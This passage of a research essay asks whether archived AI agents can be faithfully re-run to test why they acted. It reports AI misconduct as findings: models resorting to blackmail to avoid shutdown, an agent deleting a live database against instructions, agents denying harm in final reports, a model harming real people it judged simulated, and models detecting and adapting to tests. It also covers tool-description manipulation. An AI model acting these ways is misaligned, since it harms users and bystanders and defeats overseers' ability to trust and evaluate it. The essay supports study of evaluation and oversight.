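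The point of commitment also depends on the number of re-runs. If redrawing a late step changes the outcome 2% of the time, the judge will probably miss the effect with 20 runs but find it with 2,000. The point of commitment would then move later, even though the agent hadn't changed.

### Restarting real coding agents

Shen and colleagues did a similar experiment on real coding agents. They had two Qwen models attempt 150 software problems that had automatic tests, then studied 47 failed runs by the stronger model and 60 by the weaker one. For each failed run, they re-ran the recorded commands to restore the computer's state at intermediate steps, then let the agent continue from those steps many times. The stronger model needed an average of 331 continuations per run.

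Sometimes the chance of success fell sharply at one step. In one run, the agent searched for a file and turned to the wrong part of the program. It succeeded in 9 of 32 continuations from before that step and in none of 32 from after it. But in 30 of the stronger model's 47 failures, no single step accounted for even half of the loss. In simulations based on the measured success rates, the procedure found the step with the largest drop only 28% of the time. A judge may look for the one moment when the coding agent decided to report, but there may not be one.

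The point of no return was easier to establish. Shen and colleagues define it as the first step from which they can be 95% confident that the chance of success is below 15% and stays there. Extra runs don't move this point later just by revealing tiny effects, as they can under Shah's rule.

Reading the transcript was a poor substitute for restarting the agent. Shen and colleagues asked four language models to mark the first mistake in each of the 47 failed runs. Only 7 of the 188 answers named the step where the chance of success fell most. The chance of success did not fall at all at about two-thirds of the marked steps that the researchers tested. A judge who reads the log to decide where to restart could easily pick the wrong step.

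The experiment also depended on good records. Even with every command saved, Shen and colleagues could rebuild only 70 of the 94 runs they tried with the stronger model. The other 24 printed values that changed each time.

### Restarting in the middle of reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and researchers can restart them from any sentence of it. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues did this in *Thought Anchors* (2025) with a model solving difficult mathematics problems. They generated 100 continuations from each sentence and compared the final answers reached with the original sentence to those reached when the model replaced it with one of a different meaning. Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step changed the answer more than calculations did. Many calculations had little effect of their own because an earlier plan had already made them likely.

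In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) applied the method to a scenario in which a model learns that a company will shut it down and that the manager responsible is having an affair. For each of four models, they took 20 runs in which it resorted to blackmail and generated 100 continuations per sentence. When they removed an idea, the model often wrote it again later, so they kept resampling until the idea no longer reappeared.

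Some of the models wrote that their own survival came first. Removing such sentences barely changed how often the models chose blackmail, while removing plans had a larger effect. So if the coding agent wrote that it was reporting the fault because of the promised reward, the judge should not assume that the reward was the reason. But Macar and colleagues caution that their method tests only the written reasoning, and a model may have a motive it never writes down.

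They also found that inserting sentences they had written or copied from other runs into the model's reasoning had little effect on the decision. Sentences that the model itself produced at the same point had larger effects. A judge who pastes a doubt about the promise into the agent's reasoning might therefore see no change and wrongly conclude that doubt doesn't matter to the agent.

The promise could also influence the agent's reasoning without appearing in it. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", where B was wrong. They took 40 pieces of reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, removed the hint from the question, and let the model continue from part of the reasoning. The more of the reasoning they kept, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. Some of this would happen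 with any reasoning already heading for B. But the model also wrote "Wait", a sign of reconsidering, 30% less often when it had a hint.

If the judge deletes the promise but restarts the agent halfway through its task, the reasoning the agent has already written may still be influenced by the promise. The judge would then underestimate how much the promise mattered. To measure its full effect, the judge has to restart from before the agent first read the promise, even if only one run in 50 then reaches the broken monitor.

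## What besides the weights shaped the deployed model's behavior?

The archived weights alone aren't enough for the judge to restart the coding agent from a point before it read the promise, because they contain no record of what the company's software did in 2026. That software wrote the agent's instructions, described its tools, stored notes between sessions and controlled which of its messages were sent.

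### The parts of a deployed system

| Part | How it acts on behavior |
|---|---|
| System prompt | Sets the model's role, rules and priorities at the start of its context |
| Chat formatting | Marks which text came from the developer, the user, a tool or the model itself |
| Tool descriptions | Inform the model what each tool does and when to use it |
| Stored memories | Add notes about the user from earlier conversations |
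| Retrieved documents | Add web pages, files or posts that search software has picked |
| Summaries | Replace older parts of a long conversation, so that details drop out |
| Hidden reasoning | Lets the model work through a problem before it answers; other software limits its length and decides when to delete it |
| Sampling settings | Set the temperature and may exclude unlikely tokens |
| Add-on weights | Adjust the main weights for one task or customer, often from a separate file |
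| Routing | Sends each request to one of several models or groups of servers |
| Filters | Block or change text on its way into or out of the model |

Changing even a minor setting in the re-run can mislead the judge. Anthropic typically lets Claude choose only among the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to 99% or 99.9%. Suppose the coding agent had a 99.5% chance of choosing "report" and a 0.5% chance of choosing "ignore". With a 99% cutoff, "report" would be the only token left, so the agent would never ignore the fault. Without the cutoff, it would ignore the fault in about one of every 200 re-runs, and the judge would find a defection that could not have happened in 2026.

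### One sentence in the system prompt

A single sentence in the system prompt can reverse what a model does. In *History Anchors*, Rodríguez Salgado (2026) gave 17 models 100 short scenarios in which an agent has already taken three harmful actions and must choose the next one. Two of the four options are safe (notifying an authority or pausing for a review) and two are harmful (quietly carrying on or going further). One version of the system prompt only asked the model to choose an action, while the other added a sentence requiring it to stay consistent with the strategy in its history.

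When the earlier actions were harmful, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never chose a harmful option with the plain prompt, but did so in 91% to 98% of scenarios with the extra sentence. When all the earlier actions were safe, the sentence had little effect, and no model chose a harmful option more than 8% of the time. The number of earlier harmful actions needed also varied by model. One was enough for Gemini 3.1 Pro, while GPT-5.5 chose a harmful option at most 3% of the time after one and 76% of the time after two.

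A judge who had GPT-5.5's weights and a complete list of the earlier actions, but not the extra sentence, would see the model act safely in re-runs of all 100 scenarios, although with the sentence it had acted harmfully in 96. Not knowing which model had received the request could mislead the judge just as badly. With the extra sentence, Sonnet 4.6 chose a harmful option in 98% of scenarios and the smaller Haiku 4.5 in only 14%. The effect on a working agent could be smaller, because these were artificial choices from a short list, made with reasoning switched off where possible, and the extra sentence was a blunt command.

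More ordinary changes of prompt have more modest effects. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, gave 13 models the same requests under eight kinds of system prompt, such as prompts that favored answering, refusing or asking for clarification. They wanted to know whether a prompt changes how well a model tells harmful requests from harmless ones, or only how willing it is to refuse. Let H be the share of harmful requests that the model refuses and F the share of harmless ones. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. Then

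d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)].

A higher d′ means the model better separates harmful requests from harmless ones, and a lower c means it refuses more readily. Average c fell from 0.553 with prompts that favored answering to 0.302 with prompts that favored refusing, and c fell in all 13 models. The prompts changed d′ less, and in different directions for different models. If d′ is 2.4 under both prompts, the change in c raises refusals from about 74% to 82% of harmful requests and from 4% to 7% of harmless ones. The three commercial models in the study answered only about 30 requests each, so the results for them are rough.

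The coding agent likewise had to notice that the monitor was broken and then be willing to mention it. If Gupta and Tanwisuth's result carries over, a wrong system prompt is more likely to change the agent's willingness to mention the fault than its ability to notice it. If the agent said nothing in a re-run, that would then be poor evidence that it had missed the fault.

It is hard to guess from the subject of a line in the system prompt how much the line affects the model's behavior. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) reports that replacing a neutral system prompt with a security-oriented one raised Gemini 3 Flash's recall from 52.8% to 98.5%. Recall is the share of the cases a model should catch that it catches. It doesn't count false alarms, so part of the increase may have come from the model raising alarms more readily. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) compares the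 internal calculations of 17 models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights. Instructions about persona or format changed these calculations deeply, while safety instructions barely did, and deeper changes tended to go with larger effects on behavior. A judge who recovers the safety rules but not the instructions about tone and length may therefore be missing the lines that affected behavior more.

### Labels and tools

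A model reads a conversation as one sequence of tokens. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that code called a chat template builds this sequence, labeling each message with its sender and separating messages with special tokens. A template can also add text that nobody typed. *Adapting Chat Language Models Using Only Target Unlabeled Language Data* (2024) reproduces the Qwen2.5 template, which includes a default system prompt introducing the model as a helpful assistant made by Alibaba Cloud. The Qwen3 template places an empty reasoning section before the answer.

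Whether a model openly objects to a message can depend on how the message is labeled. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, put a false claim in a model's own reasoning and asked the model to check its work. They then repeated the claim, word for word, as a user's message, a tool's output or an entry in the system's memory. On arithmetic problems, Llama 3.3 70B never flagged the claim when it appeared only in the model's own reasoning. It flagged the repeated claim in 3% of cases when it was labeled as a calculator's output, 60% when it was labeled as a user's message and 87% when it was labeled as a memory entry. Phi-4 flagged the claim 93% of the time when it was labeled as a calculator's output, so the pattern depends on the model.

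Each of these percentages is based on only 30 problems, and the models often reached the right answer without mentioning the error. But mentioning the error is what matters to the judge. If the coding agent learned of the broken monitor from a tool's output and the judge's software presents the same words in a user's message, the agent might be more or less likely to report it.

Removing parts of the template has less predictable effects. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) tests models on harmful requests after deleting the markers at the start and end of messages, then the role labels, and finally the whole template. The deletions changed how safely the models responded, but no single part of the template accounted for the safety problems. The effect of the role labels varied by model.

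An agent also relies on written descriptions to choose its tools. Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, offered GPT-4.1 two tools that did the same thing. They added a sentence to one description claiming that the tool was the most effective for the purpose and that the model should call it whenever possible. GPT-4.1 used that tool correctly in 78% of cases and the other in 11%. Even when the descriptions were identical, it used the first tool listed in 80% of cases and the second in 14%.

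The results suggest that the order in which tools are listed could determine whether the coding agent alerted the security team or filed a routine ticket that nobody read for a month. They don't show that a tool's description can make an agent report something it would otherwise have ignored, because the user's request in these tests always called for a tool, and either tool could handle it.

### Memories and earlier conversations

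Many AI products extract short notes from a user's conversations and add them to the context of later ones. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) tested whether this increases sycophancy, the tendency to put agreeing with users ahead of accuracy. They generated conversations in which a user expresses a mistaken belief, then asked the model a question on that subject, giving it either the whole conversation or only the notes that a commercial memory system had taken from it.

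On moral questions, GPT-5.2 abandoned a correct answer for the user's mistaken one 5.7% of the time after reading the whole conversation. With notes from the memory system Mem0, the rate was 41.2%, although the notes averaged only 47 tokens. With two other memory systems, it was 34.3% and 18.1%. The effect was much smaller on science questions, where Mem0's notes raised the rate from 1.1% to 3.5%.

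Bensal and colleagues mainly blame the systems' notes, which keep what the user claimed and often omit the assistant's objections. With Mem0, the sycophancy rate on moral questions was 43.7% when the assistant had supported the user's mistake and 42.1% when the assistant had criticized it. The rate fell to 6.9% when the user had accepted the criticism. Replacing the notes with a summary of the conversation also reduced sycophancy.

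Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, found a similar difference with real conversations. They had 38 students use a chatbot for two weeks, then asked several models for advice about ten situations in which the person asking had behaved badly. Without any earlier conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro found no fault with the person 30% of the time. Adding a student's full history raised this by about 12 percentage points, and adding a profile based on the same history raised it by about 45. For Claude Sonnet 4, the increases were 2 and 33 points, while GPT-5.1 showed no significant change. The profiles came with an instruction to personalize the answer, which may explain part of their larger effect.

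Filling a gap with neutral text can also change the model's behavior. When Jain and colleagues used unrelated conversations instead of a student's own, Llama 4 Scout's rate still rose by 15 points.

Notes about a user's expertise could affect the coding agent most. *PersistBench* (2026) lists deference to a user's recorded expertise as one way memories make models sycophantic. Suppose the agent's memory file described its user as the engineer who built the monitor and considered its warnings harmless. The agent might then see the fault and say nothing, but report it when the judge runs the agent with an empty memory.

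### Changes that companies had to trace

A deployed model's behavior can change suddenly even when its weights stay the same. On July 7, 2025, xAI updated the software behind Grok, its chatbot on the social network X, and accidentally brought back outdated instructions. Grok began posting antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". According to xAI's statement, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the update was live for 16 hours.

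The company tested the instructions and blamed three lines. One was an instruction to reflect the tone and context of the post Grok was answering, which led Grok to repeat hateful views from earlier in a thread. As in Rodríguez Salgado's experiment, the harm came from an instruction to follow the context combined with a bad context, a combination nobody could have discovered from the weights alone.

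Faults in serving software can be harder to trace. Besides the bug that produced Thai and Chinese characters, Anthropic found two others in August and September 2025. One sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer contexts, where the answers were worse. It affected 0.8% of requests when it began on August 5 and 16% in the worst hour of August 31, after a routine change in how the servers shared work. Later messages in a conversation tended to go to the same wrong server. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message sent to the wrong servers before engineers corrected the routing in September.

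The other bug was in a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens, which sometimes dropped the most likely one. Whether this happened could depend on the batch size and on whether engineers had switched on debugging tools. Anthropic confirmed the bug on Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected it on Opus 3 and Sonnet 4, but could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4. Privacy rules also limited which conversations its engineers could read. If engineers with the original servers couldn't determine within weeks whether the bug had affected Sonnet 4, a judge with only the weights would have little hope of doing so decades later.

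In spring 2026, Claude Code users complained again. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in its products:

| Change | Dates | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | March 4 to April 7 | Users found Claude Code less intelligent |
| Bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | Claude became forgetful and repetitive, and made odd tool choices |
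| Word limits in the system prompt | April 16 to April 20 | Scores fell by 3% on one evaluation |

The changes did not affect developers who used the same models through Anthropic's API. A judge who loaded the weights into plain serving software would have seen the same behavior as those developers and missed all three problems.

The deletion bug affected sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. The software was supposed to delete old reasoning once, when the user came back, but it also did so on every later turn, keeping only the latest block. As Claude kept working, it had less and less of a record of why it had made its earlier choices. The coding agent could have noticed the broken monitor, planned in its reasoning to report it after finishing the current step, and then lost the plan.

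Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause, partly because two unrelated experiments hid the bug from its engineers. InfoQ (2026) adds that employees were using different versions of the software from customers. Stella Laurenzo, an outsider, still detected a change by studying 6,852 Claude Code session files. She found that the agent had moved from researching first toward editing first. Researchers can use such logs to detect a change in behavior before anyone knows which part of the system caused it.

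A system prompt can also hide a habit that the weights have. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) describes how OpenAI's training for a "Nerdy" personality left its models prone to mentioning goblins. OpenAI added an instruction to avoid goblins and similar creatures unless they were clearly relevant. When Grok 4 kept looking up Elon Musk's opinions before answering sensitive questions, xAI first changed the system prompt and said it was still working on a fix to the model itself (The Decoder, 2025). A re-run without such instructions could produce bad behavior that the company's prompt had prevented, and the judge might blame the agent for it.

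Weights, prompt and memory can also act together. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users and encourage their doubts and anger. The update changed the weights, but it also launched with a system message that had unintended effects, according to an OpenAI model designer quoted in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company changed the system prompt two days after the release to limit the damage, then took about 24 hours to restore the old model. OpenAI also found that memory made the flattery worse for some users, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Anyone who re-ran the April weights would have to decide which prompt to use, and would still miss the effect of a particular user's memory.

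### What could silence the coding agent

The coding agent reported the fault in 2026. Even with the promise in its context, it might stay silent in a re-run for any of these reasons:

- The original system prompt included a line about reporting problems with monitoring, and the judge's copy doesn't.
- The agent had worked out in its hidden reasoning that the monitor was broken, and nobody kept that reasoning.
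- A stored note recorded that this user had welcomed an earlier warning.
- The agent had a tool for alerting the security team, and the judge's list of tools leaves it out.
- The company had trained add-on weights for security work and archived only the main ones.

A missing filter would cause a different mistake. If a filter blocked the agent's message in 2026, a log of delivered messages would not include it, even though the agent had tried to report.

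The judge can narrow some of these gaps to a few possibilities. A company usually gives the same system prompt, template and tool list to many agents, so copies may survive in other records. Some are public. Engadget reports that xAI put Grok's new system prompt online after the July 2025 incident. Suppose the judge finds three versions of the coding agent's prompt from the right month and tests each one. The agent reports the fault in 72%, 70% and 66% of runs with the promise, and in 45%, 40% and 35% without it. The promise adds between 27 and 31 percentage points in every version, so the judge doesn't need to know which one the company used. But a fourth version might order the agent to report every monitoring fault. If the agent then reported the fault in 99% of runs with the promise and 98% without it, the judge would have to find out whether this was the version the company used.

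The log could help the judge identify which prompt was used, because the judge can calculate how probable the recorded text is under each one. If one version of the prompt makes every token 1% more probable than another version does, it makes a text of 1,000 tokens about 21,000 times more probable. That would be strong evidence for that version, provided the rest of the context is right. If the versions make the text about equally probable, the judge can't tell from the log which was used.

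The judge has no list of versions to try for one user's memory file, a summary that a model wrote partway through the task, or hidden reasoning that the software deleted. The judge could invent a thousand plausible memory files and average the results, but the average might not match any user. If the agent would report the fault 95% of the time with half of the company's users and 45% of the time with the other half, the average would be 70%, which is 25 points off for every user.

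## Can the original situation be rebuilt closely enough?

If the records are complete, the judge can play back the coding agent's recorded outputs without running the agent, and see every message and command as it appeared in 2026. Playback helps the judge check what happened and in what order, but it can't show what the agent would have done without the promise. For that, the judge has to run the model again in a rebuilt environment.

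### Playing back a recorded run

Playback can fail if the record covers only the model. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes an open-source program of the same name that records an agent's run and can replay it in several ways. Its "forensic" mode only displays the record. Its "mocked" mode runs the agent's software again but answers each request to the model with the recorded response. Its "exact" mode runs the model too, and will not start if the original weights or software are missing.

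He tested the mocked mode on ten runs of an agent that decides whether software is ready for release. None of the ten replays called a live model, but only two finished within the five-minute limit. The other eight got stuck trying to reach other computers. NovaFabric had substituted recorded responses for the model's but not for the tools', so the agent's software still sent its tool calls to the live environment.

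Decades later, the computers the coding agent used will be gone, so a replay of this kind would stop at the first tool call that needed one of them. A call that did reach a working system could send a message or delete a file a second time.

Seyedkazemi Ardebili wrote in an October 2026 report that the mocked mode in a newer version also serves recorded results for some kinds of tools. It stops with an error as soon as the replayed run requests something that isn't in the record. He has not yet repeated his test with this version.

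The record can also have gaps that nobody notices. In an early version of NovaFabric, the logs of network calls, file changes and human approvals were empty in every real run, because a bug discarded these events without an error message. Seyedkazemi Ardebili found the bug only when he compared the records with a list of what each run should have produced. A judge with records like these might conclude that the coding agent had changed no files and asked nobody for approval.

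### Branching off from a log

*The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes ActiveGraph, a system that records both model and tool responses. It stores each model response under a fingerprint computed from the whole request, and each tool response under the tool's name and a fingerprint of its inputs. When the software makes the same request during a replay, it gets the recorded response. A strict mode compares the new events with the old ones and stops at the first difference.

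Nakajima's example is an agent that researches three companies for an investor, using 103 model calls and 48 tool calls. Two runs produce identical logs. Both use responses recorded in advance, so the match shows that the bookkeeping works, but not that a live agent would repeat itself. Nakajima makes the same distinction and claims only that replaying an existing log is deterministic.

ActiveGraph can also "fork" a run by copying the log up to a chosen event, changing something and continuing live from there. If the judge forks a 200-step run at step 150, the earlier steps don't have to be run again. Nakajima presents this as a way to ask what would have happened if someone had acted differently. But the model continues with new random numbers, so a fork is one sample from an intervention, not a counterfactual about the original run.

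When the judge deletes the promise, every later request to the model changes, so no recorded model response matches and the model has to run live. The judge can still reuse recorded tool responses as long as the agent makes the same calls. The log has the contents of any file the agent opened in 2026, but if the agent now opens a different one, the judge needs a copy of the company's files or has to invent plausible contents.

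### Rebuilding incidents from news reports

Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, tested how far researchers can get with very little of the original record. They used public reports to rebuild 96 incidents in which AI agents had caused harm or given an attacker what they wanted. The largest earlier effort they list covered 12 agent incidents and reran only the recorded commands, without letting a model decide again what to do.

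One of their cases is from July 2025, when a coding agent made by Replit deleted a customer's live database. The user had repeatedly told it to change nothing without permission. According to the report, the cause was that the agent's development work and the live site shared one database. Wang and colleagues built a small software project in which a user asks the agent to fix a broken search function. Changes are officially frozen, and running the project's tests wipes 1,206 live records. They also built a matched control, a copy that removes only the blamed cause by having the tests use a temporary database.

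They treat each report as a claim that a hazard H makes a harm h more likely. For a given model, the size of the effect is

Pr[h | do(H)] − Pr[h | do(not H)],

where "do" means that the experimenter adds or removes the hazard instead of waiting for it to occur. They estimate it by running the model several times in both versions and subtracting one harm rate from the other.

Reports leave out a lot and rarely include the system prompt. Wang and colleagues filled the gaps with neutral defaults, such as a generic prompt or one taken from the product's documentation. They added no rule, pressure or hint that the report didn't mention, because any of these could change the agent's decision.

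AI agents did most of the building, and a model from a different company reviewed each replication. A program checked the files, messages and accounts at the end of each session to determine whether harm had occurred. Wang and colleagues were right not to trust the agents' own reports, since Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm in its final message in 77 of 136 harmful sessions. If the judge's record consists mainly of what the coding agent wrote about its work, it may be a poor basis for a reconstruction.

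The project collected 253 reports and checked them against more detailed sources. It corrected 76 and found that 2 were wrong. Wang and colleagues produced 108 replications of the 96 incidents and ran five current models three times in each version. The models caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of runs with the hazard and in at most 1% of runs without it.

They also report that they reproduced the harm in 89% of the replications, but this figure includes later attempts:

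| Result | Replications |
|---|---|
| At least one of the five current models caused the harm | 57 |
| Only older or weaker models caused it | 23 |
| A model caused it after changes to the replication | 16 |
| No model caused it | 12 |

In 89% of the replications, some model caused the harm at least once in a version that Wang and colleagues considered faithful to the report. In 32 of the first 57 replications, the difference from the control was statistically clear.

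### What a successful rebuild shows

If a replication shows a clear difference between sessions with the blamed cause and control sessions without it, that cause is enough to produce the harm with at least some current models. In the Replit case, the models wiped the live records in about half of the sessions with the blamed cause and in none of the 15 control sessions. But the result depended heavily on the model, and GPT-5.6-luna never wiped the records when Wang and colleagues ran it 60 more times on this case.

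They mostly couldn't test the model from the original incident, because few reports name it. So their result can't show why Replit's agent deleted the database in July 2025, or how likely it was to do so. The judge in the broken-monitor case can test the original model, because its weights are in the archive.

The very low harm rates in the controls are also less informative than they look, because Wang and colleagues built each control so that even a reckless agent could not cause the harm. In the Replit control, an agent can run the tests as carelessly as before, and the live records survive because the tests no longer touch them. In the judge's control, by contrast, removing the promise would leave the monitor broken and the agent still able to report it, so the reporting rate could be anything from 0% to 100%.

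Another of their experiments is closer to what the judge needs. They returned to the first harmful step in each of 208 harmful sessions and had the same model choose again five times. They then repeated this with one change to the context, such as removing the user's request for the step or adding a warning. Because any added text might affect the model, they compared each warning with a neutral note of the same length. In 118 sessions, at least one change cut the harm rate by at least half. Only 14 of the harmful steps were ones the model seldom repeated when the context was unchanged.

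The judge could similarly replace the promise with an irrelevant sentence of equal length, so that removing it doesn't also shorten the context.

Small details of the environment mattered a great deal. In a replication of an incident involving many agents, one line of a configuration file listed a shared message board, and 11 of the 35 agents that could not finish their task asked for help there. When the line listed a read-only page instead, none of the 70 agents in the run posted anything, although the board was still there.

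Across all the replications, differences between incidents explained 75% of the variation in harm rates, and differences between models explained 2%. The model's share looks small because the incidents were very unlike one another, so it doesn't show that the judge can ignore the exact model and consider only the surroundings. In 39 of the 108 replications, some of the five models caused the harm and others didn't. In one incident, an agent gave away $441,000 in cryptocurrency by mistake. GPT-5.6-luna did not repeat the mistake in 63 sessions, but the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B did.

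### Two rebuilds of the same incident

Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.6-sol rebuild 11 of the incidents without seeing the existing replications, then tested both sets on Gemini 3.5 Flash. Harm occurred in 11 of 30 sessions with the new set and 11 of 33 with the old one. But for 5 of the 11 incidents, the harm occurred in one set and not the other.

With about three sessions per incident, chance could explain some of the disagreement. The result still gives the judge reason for caution, because errors in individual reconstructions may cancel out in a total over many incidents, but the judge has only one incident. The judge could have several teams rebuild the situation independently and see how much the reporting rate varies between their versions.

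### Why some rebuilds failed

The five models did not cause the harm in 51 replications, so Wang and colleagues had AI agents read the transcripts to find out why. Eleven replications lacked a product detail that the report had left out, such as whether the interface displayed images. With the missing details added, 8 of the 11 reproduced the harm. Another 3 replications did so once the agent had more turns.

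Twelve replications never reproduced the harm. Seven were based on incidents in which agents had deleted data or made other destructive changes. For these, the report included the final command but little about the session before it, so Wang and colleagues had to guess the earlier conversation and the tool outputs that had led to that command. In three others, the original agent had left the test environment it was supposed to stay in, but nothing in the rebuilt task gave a model a reason to do so. The last two involved malicious instructions hidden in ordinary text, which the model recognized as attacks and refused to follow.

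Some surroundings can't be rebuilt. In the message board incident, later events depended on flaws in the company's computer systems, so Wang and colleagues reproduced only the agents' first decision.

A failed replication is therefore weak evidence that a report is false. If the coding agent ignores the fault in a rebuilt session, that may also be because a conversation is missing. Wang and colleagues suggest that a future version could fill in the missing context in many plausible ways and run each one.

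Software added later can also interfere with a re-run. In a test of a sixth model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic's safety filter returned empty replies to 30 of the replications. A judge who ran the archived weights behind a newer filter might get no answer in exactly the situations that matter.

Revising a failed rebuild until it produces a particular behavior can bias the result. Wang and colleagues revised their replications until a model caused the harm or they ran out of acceptable changes. To limit the bias, they allowed only changes that fit the report and made the same changes to the controls. A judge who kept revising until the agent reported the fault would be selecting the versions in which it is most likely to do so.

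Suppose three reconstructions seem equally plausible, and the agent reports the fault in 90%, 50% and 10% of runs. The judge knows that the agent did report the fault in 2026, which makes the 90% version the most likely but doesn't rule out the others. Weighting each version by how well it predicted the report gives them probabilities of 60%, 33% and 7%. The judge's best estimate of the reporting rate is then about 71%, compared with 90% if the judge had used only the version that best matched the record.

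### Would the agent take the re-run for real?

If the judge gives the coding agent exactly the recorded context, the agent can't tell that it is in a re-run, because its input is the same as in 2026. It can find signs of the re-run only where the judge has filled a gap, changed the text or simulated what comes next. These departures from the record also let a reconstruction show things that playback can't.

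Recent models can often tell when they are being tested. Fortune (2025) reported this about Claude Sonnet 4.5, and AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that OpenAI finds the same in its newer models.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tried something very close to what the judge wants to do. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 took harmful actions against real people uninvolved in the test. It had described them as simulated. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated why the model acted this way. Unlike Wang and colleagues, they had the same model and the full transcript.

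They used the test's own software to summarize the transcript up to just before a key action. Then they edited the summary to add evidence that the people were real and not part of the test, and let the model continue from it for up to 50 turns. A simulator without internet access wrote realistic tool responses based on the original transcript.

Even with 16 such edits, Mythos 5 took the harmful actions in every observed run. Yet with only about four edits, when asked directly, it already said more often than not that these actions would harm real people and were outside its task. Five other models also often went ahead in situations where they said, when asked, that doing so would harm real people. So the judge can't replace a re-run by asking the archived agent whether it would have reported the fault.

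The edits may have influenced the model less than evidence it found itself would have. In the blackmail experiments described earlier, sentences that researchers inserted into a model's reasoning had little effect on its decision. If edited summaries work the same way, Mythos 5 might have responded somewhat more to real evidence in July than it did to the edits in the re-runs.

Järviniemi and colleagues left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of these experiments because it recognized the simulation too often for them to trust the results. They also suspect that Claude Opus 5.5 behaved better than earlier Claude models partly because it was more aware that it might be in an alignment evaluation. In a separate set of simulated scenarios, they found that Anthropic's newer models were more aware of this possibility.

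These results suggest that suspecting a situation is artificial can make a model behave better or worse. A model that suspects its alignment is being tested tends to behave well. A model that thinks the people around it are simulated may do things it would otherwise avoid, as Mythos 5 seems to have done with real people. The coding agent may have thought in 2026 that the broken monitor was part of a test. If so, a re-run that convinced it that everything was real would be less faithful than one that left it with the same doubts.

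### Clues that could give a re-run away

If the judge restarts the agent in 2056 and its software shows the true date, the agent will see that its files and instructions are 30 years old. If the judge sets the clock back to 2026, every other date has to match, including those in file records, software versions and the security certificates of websites. Models use dates as evidence. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes reasoning in which Mythos 5 considered the date and whether GitHub, a website where programmers share code, was genuine, and concluded that it was probably "actually in 2026".

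Many websites from 2026 will have disappeared. If the agent looks up the monitor's documentation and gets no answer, it may suspect that it is in a sealed test environment. The judge can serve saved copies of pages, but a copy has no working search box, and its links may lead to pages that nobody saved.

People are harder to replace. If the agent asks a security engineer about the monitor, another model will have to write the engineer's reply. The reply might arrive within seconds in the middle of the night, or show no knowledge of a conversation from the previous week. AIAIAI.FYI points out that inconsistent tool responses and data can reveal to a model that it is being tested.

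The judge has some advantages. The archived agent will never get better at spotting a simulation, while the tools for building one should improve. The agent also can't recognize its own case from its training data, because its training ended before the events of 2026. Models trained later might. When Wang and colleagues showed three models the opening of each replication, the models named the right incident for 12 of the 108.

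The judge could also test the reconstruction by showing copies of the agent a mix of real 2026 transcripts and rebuilt ones, and asking them which are real. If the copies do no better than guessing, the reconstruction probably contains few obvious clues that it is a rebuild. This isn't conclusive, because a model's statements about its situation don't always match its behavior.

### How suspicion changes the result

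A matched control doesn't remove the effect of suspicion, even if the agent is equally suspicious with and without the promise. Suppose an agent that suspects a test reports the fault 97% of the time with the promise and 94% without it, while an agent that doesn't suspect a test reports it 67% of the time with the promise and 34% without it. Suppose also that the agent suspected a test in 10% of runs in 2026 and does so in 60% of re-runs.

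| | 2026 | Re-run |
|---|---|---|
| Reports with the promise | 70% | 85% |
| Reports without the promise | 40% | 70% |
| Effect of the promise | 30 points | 15 points |

The re-run makes the agent look more cooperative than it was and the promise look half as effective. More runs would not help, because suspicion affects all of them.

The judge could discard the re-runs in which the agent writes that it may be in a test, but models don't always write this down. Anthropic found that Mythos 5's awareness of being evaluated was significant and "not always verbalized". Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that the company also thinks its models may recognize tests more consistently than researchers currently believe. If the coding agent wrote down its suspicion in only half of the runs where it had one, the remaining runs would give reporting rates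 of about 80% with the promise and 60% without it, so the promise would still seem to add only 20 points instead of 30.

If suspicion usually makes an agent behave better, the judge learns more from a re-run in which the agent ignores the fault than from one in which it reports the fault. Järviniemi and colleagues similarly recommend that evaluators treat bad behavior as important evidence even when the model writes that its surroundings are simulated. But a model might also ignore a fault because it thinks the fault isn't real, so the judge would have to check its reasoning for signs of this.

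### If the agent expected a re-run

The discussion so far has assumed that the agent in 2026 had no particular reason to expect a re-run. If its developers had announced one, as in Davidson's proposal to simulate an AI at the point where it chooses, the announcement would have been part of the situation in which the agent acted.

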